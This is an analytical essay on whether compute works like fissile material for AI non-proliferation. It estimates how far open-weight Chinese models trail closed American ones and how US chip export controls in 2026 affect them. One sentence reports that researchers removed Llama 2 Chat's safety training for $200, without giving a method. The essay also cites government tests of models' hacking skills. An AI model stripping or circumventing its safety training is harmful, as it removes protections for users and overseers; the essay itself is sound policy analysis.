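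### Civil and military uses

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that nuclear technology and AI both need finite physical inputs, but think the differences matter more. They argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, because enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing used fuel have no peaceful purpose. AI has no such line, since a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

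The line between civilian and military use of fissile material is less clear than is sometimes claimed. Japan has separated plutonium from the spent fuel of its power reactors, India plans to use such plutonium as reactor fuel, and the United States made highly enriched uranium for naval reactors. Still, a stock of 90% enriched uranium in a country without nuclear submarines is a strong sign of a weapons programme, and no feature of a chip or a data centre gives a similar sign.

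Controls on AI chips would not affect most computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 these chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. But the controls would affect nearly everyone who builds large AI systems, most of them private companies. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Withholding chips therefore also restricts ordinary commerce, which gives buyers and sellers more reason to look for ways around the rules.

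### Copying the finished model

China reportedly gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for at least two bombs. The transfer reduced China's own stock, and Pakistan could use the material only once. A developer that publishes a model's weights, by contrast, still has them, and anyone who downloads them can make more copies at almost no cost.

Someone with the weights of a trained model and moderate skill in machine learning can skip the training, the part that needs the most compute. Sastry and colleagues regard this as a significant limit of the comparison, since knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, as Libya found with its drawings. They estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. They also report that researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published, for $200 on a single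 chip.

Chips can limit who trains a model, but not who uses it once its weights are released. According to Klyman and Piliero, many models only one generation behind the best were free to download in 2024. A follower satisfied with such a model does not have to wait to train its own. A follower that wants to match a newer model with private weights must still train its own or steal the weights.

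Governments can also try to control the model itself. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had placed export controls on the latest models from the American developer Anthropic, which then closed all public access to them. Such controls can work only while the developer holds the only copies.

A follower who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, and Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that 80 to 90% of AI computing goes into running models rather than training them. A follower with downloaded weights but few chips has the model's capabilities but can use them only on a small scale.

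### How much compute is enough?

A state with half the highly enriched uranium it needs for a bomb cannot build one, but a developer with half the compute can still train a somewhat weaker model. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, a relationship they call scaling laws. Horowitz and Kahn argue that even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's power, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs.

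Compute resembles the material for an arsenal more than the material for a first bomb, in that each extra chip allows a slightly better model or more copies of one, just as each extra kilogram of plutonium allows a slightly larger arsenal.

Particular skills may still have thresholds. Sastry and colleagues note that performance on individual tasks can jump suddenly as models grow, although other researchers attribute some of these jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly right answers. Nobody can say in advance how much compute a given skill requires, so AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained on biological sequence data. The lower threshold suggests that a small specialised model can concern a government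 more than a large general one.

The requirement also changes over time. As algorithms and chips improve, reaching a given level of capability takes less compute, but building the best model available takes more. Only the first trend has a parallel in nuclear weapons. Designers have cut the amount of HEU in a bomb, while the goal of a first programme has stayed much the same. Compute will hold back an AI follower more if it is trying to catch up with a leader that keeps improving than if it is trying to match last year's model.

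### What scholars use the comparison for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. The works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that they use the comparison in three main ways.

Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapt nuclear deterrence, arguing that states could discourage each other from seeking dominance in AI because each could sabotage the other's projects. Others look for mistakes to avoid, often citing the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Still others cite the plan to show that governments once took drastic ideas seriously, and so might consider an international monopoly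 over compute.

Hatz argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and that a difference can be a useful lesson. This is a reasonable defence of borrowing ideas, but it does not cover forecasts. Anyone who expects AI followers to take a long time because bomb programmes did assumes that the same thing causes the delay in both cases. Hatz also included only works that draw advice from a nuclear case, so the review over-represents people who find the comparison useful.

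One of the works in the review, by the philosopher Toby Ord, depends on this assumption. Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that important ideas in AI would leak even under strict secrecy, and that rival teams would stay close behind the leader. But the Soviets had the stolen design years before they had the plutonium. If compute works like fissile material, a rival with stolen ideas could still be far behind. Ord's conclusion is more plausible if ideas matter more than chips, or if the rival steals the model weights.

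### Control and pace

The comparison is often used to support two different claims, that governments can control compute and that compute sets the pace of AI development. Either can be true without the other. Pakistan spent most of its programme working towards weapon-grade uranium, and export controls failed to stop the programme, so material set the pace even though foreign governments did not control it. The reverse could have happened in France, which had enough plutonium for a first device by mid-1959, so cutting off its uranium supply after that would not have delayed the test.

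Sastry and colleagues argue separately that compute is important and that governments can control it, but an important input does not necessarily set the pace of a project. They note that compute makes up a large share of leading developers' costs, yet the most expensive part of a project is not always the slowest. They also say that companies with budgets of billions of dollars waited months or years for large orders of chips. These waits are better evidence that compute sets the pace, because waiting for a delivery can delay a whole project, but only if the rest of the work is ready.

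The paper's figures allow a rough calculation. It puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It assumes that one of Nvidia's H100 chips could do at most 990 trillion operations a second and would achieve 30% of that in practice. The time needed is

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × top speed × share achieved)

A developer with 20,000 chips can finish training in about 39 days. One with 2,000 chips needs about 13 months, if the smaller cluster works equally well. Suppose both developers first need six months to prepare the data and software. Doubling the number of chips would save the larger developer less than three weeks and the smaller one more than six months. A supplier could withhold chips from either, but chips are the main constraint on the schedule only for the smaller developer.

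In practice the division is less clear, because preparation uses compute too. Researchers test ideas by training experimental models, so a chip shortage can also slow the search for better ideas, much as a lack of plutonium held up some design work at Los Alamos. But some advances need no extra compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

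Supporters and critics of controls disagree more about whether AI can be contained than about timing. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls may influence when a capability becomes available, not whether it does. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give a country "a window of time" before its competitors catch up. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also rejects containment, but wants societies to make the most of "adaptation buffers", the time they have to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. Chip controls can lengthen that time only if a lack of compute is what holds followers back.

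## Has access to compute set how far behind AI followers are?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the leading Chinese developers have less compute than their American rivals. If compute sets the pace for followers, the Chinese developers should be far behind. Outsiders can check this because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Several groups have compared these open-weight models with the best closed models, whose weights are private, and most found that the open models trailed by three to seven months in 2026.

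### How researchers measure the lag

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They compared models on an index that combines scores on many standard tests. For each day, they measured the lag from the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better than that day's best open model. The best open model was about 8 points behind on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

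The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson allowed for uncertainty by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5, and scored slightly higher. But Epoch counts from the day a closed model surpassed K2.6's level, not from GPT-5's release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of that level by 18 November 2025, so on this stricter test K2.6 was at least five months behind.

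The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated computer networks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI put open models' lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025.

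Other tests give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months at interpreting photographs of half-built furniture. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older.

These figures probably understate how far behind open models are. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public, and Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their best models, so the leader may be further ahead than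 the tests show.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would soon match two closed models from April 2026 that had made unusually large gains in hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Epoch's figure of four months is half the true general lag, that lag is about eight months.

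### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

The compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, so a follower with few chips can catch up by waiting. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 image-recognition program had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, or about 1.7 per year.

The compute requirement has fallen faster for language models. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of automation, cites a 2024 study by Ho and others, which found that the requirement halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. Their data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

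Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a figure of about six. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* according to

*C* = *s* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *s* is the gain from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an estimate of 0.168 for *s*. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Since exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about six, a developer could reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute needed a year earlier.

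That estimate is very uncertain because *s* comes from only 12 models in three of Meta's Llama families. The separate estimates for the families are falls by factors of 5, 4 and 20 a year, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, because the compute spent on the stronger model would not be counted.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, measures how quickly others could match a capability, by any means available, once somebody had reached it. For each of a series of capability levels, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median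 line, and by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average of all the lines.

According to the full post, one individual line fell twofold a year and another 30,000-fold. A critic in the comments argued that such a spread shows the method is unreliable, and that newer models look efficient partly because developers train them for the tests. The researcher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with a range from 2 to 200. The critic accepted that three times a year is too low for followers.

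Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and gives a best guess of about ten times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and acknowledges that one of their own earlier estimates may have been up to nine times too high.

### How long should a follower have to wait?

These rates allow a simple calculation. Suppose a leader trains a model with compute *C*, and a follower can afford only *C*/*k*. If the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year, then after *t* years it is *C*/*a*ᵗ. The follower can match the model once this has dropped to *C*/*k*, which happens when *a*ᵗ = *k*, so

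*t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *a*

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, *k* is 10 and ln *k* is about 2.30. If *a* is 3, ln *a* is about 1.10, and the follower needs 2.1 years, or 25 months. The table gives the wait for other rates. Its last two columns solve the formula for *k* to show how large a compute gap would produce a lag of four or eight months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*a*) | Source | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Gap (*k*) for a 4-month lag | Gap (*k*) for an 8-month lag |
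|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and others (2024) | 25 months | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 15 months | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 12 months | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 3.9 | 15 |

A follower's wait grows slowly as the compute gap widens. Halving its compute adds ln 2 ÷ ln *a* years, which is about eight months if *a* is 3 and two months if *a* is 60. By contrast, a state making HEU with half as many centrifuges takes twice as long to make enough for a bomb.

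The formula leaves out some things that would help a follower. The follower's own compute usually grows too. If it doubles every year, the effective rate is 2*a* instead of *a*, which cuts the 25 months to 15. A follower can also make up for having fewer chips by training for longer.

A follower restricted to small training runs may gain less from a new idea than the leader does, because some improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In one experiment that Epoch describes, the transformer needed about six times less compute than an older design, and in a run thirty times larger it needed 26 times less.

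### Why is the lag only a few months?

The compute gap between leaders and followers seems more than large enough to cause a longer lag than the one observed. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels this figure speculative, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and its score was within the margin of error of GPT-5's. For that gap, the formula predicts a lag of 16 months if the compute requirement falls sixfold each year, and seven months if it falls 60-fold.

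The gap that matters may be smaller. Most estimates cover only pre-training, and developers do not publish their totals. Leaders also differ in how well they use their compute. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over seven times as many as GPT-5, yet GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher. K2.5 used 86 times less compute than Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. The size of a follower's gap therefore depends heavily on which leader it is compared with, and GPT-5 is the more informative comparison.

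Even so, an elevenfold gap is much larger than the 1.8-fold gap that would explain a four-month lag at sixfold growth per year. For this explanation to be enough on its own, the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of six.

Published methods probably account for some of the difference. Researchers share many of their results, and MIRI's researcher notes that one company's success shows everyone else that the goal is possible, as Hiroshima did for nuclear physicists. The availability of methods also helps to explain Meta's delay in catching up with GPT-4, which access to compute cannot. Meta is an American company and faced no export controls, but it took more than a year to match GPT-4 with its largest Llama 3 model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Meta evidently did not lack chips, and MIRI's critic wrote that people widely believe it used a great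 deal of compute on that model to make up for inefficient algorithms.

Followers also train on leaders' outputs, a method called distillation. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one. Epoch reports that it kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. The follower benefits from compute the leader has already used, much as Pakistan saved years of enrichment if it did receive HEU from China. Distillation can also leave gaps in a follower's abilities. The Decoder offers this as one possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on the hardest hacking tasks, since a model that imitates answers may not learn skills that those answers seldom show.

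Nobody outside these companies knows how much they rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, their lag depends on the leader as well as on their own chips. They could not pass the leader by imitating it, and the leader could slow them down by withholding its outputs.

Finally, the lag may be longer than four months. If it is eight, MIRI's rates imply a compute gap of 6 to 15 times, which fits Epoch's estimate of eleven. But this reasoning is partly circular, because MIRI derived its rates from how soon low-compute models matched earlier ones, and several of those models came from the same Chinese companies whose lag the rates are meant to explain. Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year avoids most of this problem by leaving out distilled models, and at that rate even an eight-month lag implies a gap of only 3.3 times.

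Compute therefore seems to explain part of the lag, while distillation, published methods or both make it shorter than compute alone would allow.

### What happened when chips became harder to get?

The lags measured up to mid-2026 are poor evidence of how Chinese developers would do without American chips, because those developers still had access to such chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that 24% of China's AI compute came from data centres that Chinese companies rented abroad and another 22% from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

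Legal sales were more erratic. In January 2026, after President Trump had said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the United States began to consider export applications case by case. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. China added to the resulting shortage by restricting imports, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

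On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that data centres abroad would need a licence to supply Chinese customers with large amounts of compute. The rule took effect three days later. If it stopped China from renting any compute abroad, and other measures stopped all smuggling, China would lose 46% of its AI compute. By the formula, having 54% as much compute for training would add two months to the lag if the compute requirement falls 60-fold a year, or seven months if it falls threefold. The loss would probably be smaller at first, because past enforcement has had gaps and smuggled chips already in China will keep working.

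Chinese factories cannot quickly make up the difference. Huawei, which makes the country's most powerful AI chips, planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest model in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Many of these chips are in a data centre in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest in China but has only about 7% of the compute of the largest American one. American controls on chip-making machines limit Chinese output. SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of its capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the newest chips, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

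Followers, however, do not need very many chips to train models like those they have released so far. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. At the speed that Sastry and colleagues assume for Nvidia's older H100, 10,000 chips could complete all of DeepSeek-V3.2's training, which Epoch estimates at 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, in about 16 days. A company that wanted to match the leader's compute would need a final training run the size of GPT-5's, which would take the same number of chips eight and a half months.

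AI developers need compute for research as well as for training runs. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research, and especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed during the past year, partly because of compute shortages. A review reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that researchers have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest advances. A follower that copies finished methods needs much less compute for research than one that tries to take the lead.

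The best evidence that compute sets the pace would be a planned release delayed by a shortage of chips, and there are early signs of this. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that reduced access to compute could make a future model take longer to develop. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, and Reuters reported that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia.

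This evidence is not yet conclusive. The rule was only days old, and a model due in November must have been nearly finished, so GLM-5.5 may have been late for other reasons. Companies also have an incentive to blame a foreign government for their delays. Their statements about schedules predate the rule's full effect, however, and the lag in 2027 will test them. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in Global Times, cites a CNBC report that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen through that year. The CNBC report attributes this to efforts to limit distillation as well as to the chip rules, so a wider gap would not show that chips alone were responsible.

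### Does compute limit use more than training?

The United States had only 13 bombs two years after its first test, partly because plutonium was scarce. Chinese developers may similarly be able to train a good model but lack enough chips to run it for everyone who wants it.

Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In October it apologised for limiting use after an update. DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot since mid-November, for example by limiting the length of the documents it will read. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek was moving compute to training.

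Compute for training is hard to separate from compute for serving customers, because a company can switch the same chips between the two from one day to the next. When chips are short, it can choose which work suffers, and DeepSeek chose to protect training. Customers may therefore notice a shortage before the company falls further behind in capability, even if it needs more compute for both.

Chinese chips are also more useful for running existing models than for training new ones. The leading Chinese developers have continued to rely on Nvidia's chips to train their main models, especially in the early stages. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in showing that the controls have failed, that Huawei and Cambricon processors could already handle many of the tasks involved in running models. If so, Chinese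 factories could supply chips for large-scale use more easily than chips for training. DeepSeek has been training its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips, and if that succeeds, the difference between training and use will matter less.

Publishing the weights loosens the limit further, because the developer does not have to run the model itself. Epoch did some of its tests of DeepSeek and Moonshot models through Fireworks and Together, American companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware. A shortage of chips in China limits how many people DeepSeek can serve itself, but not how many people elsewhere can use its models.
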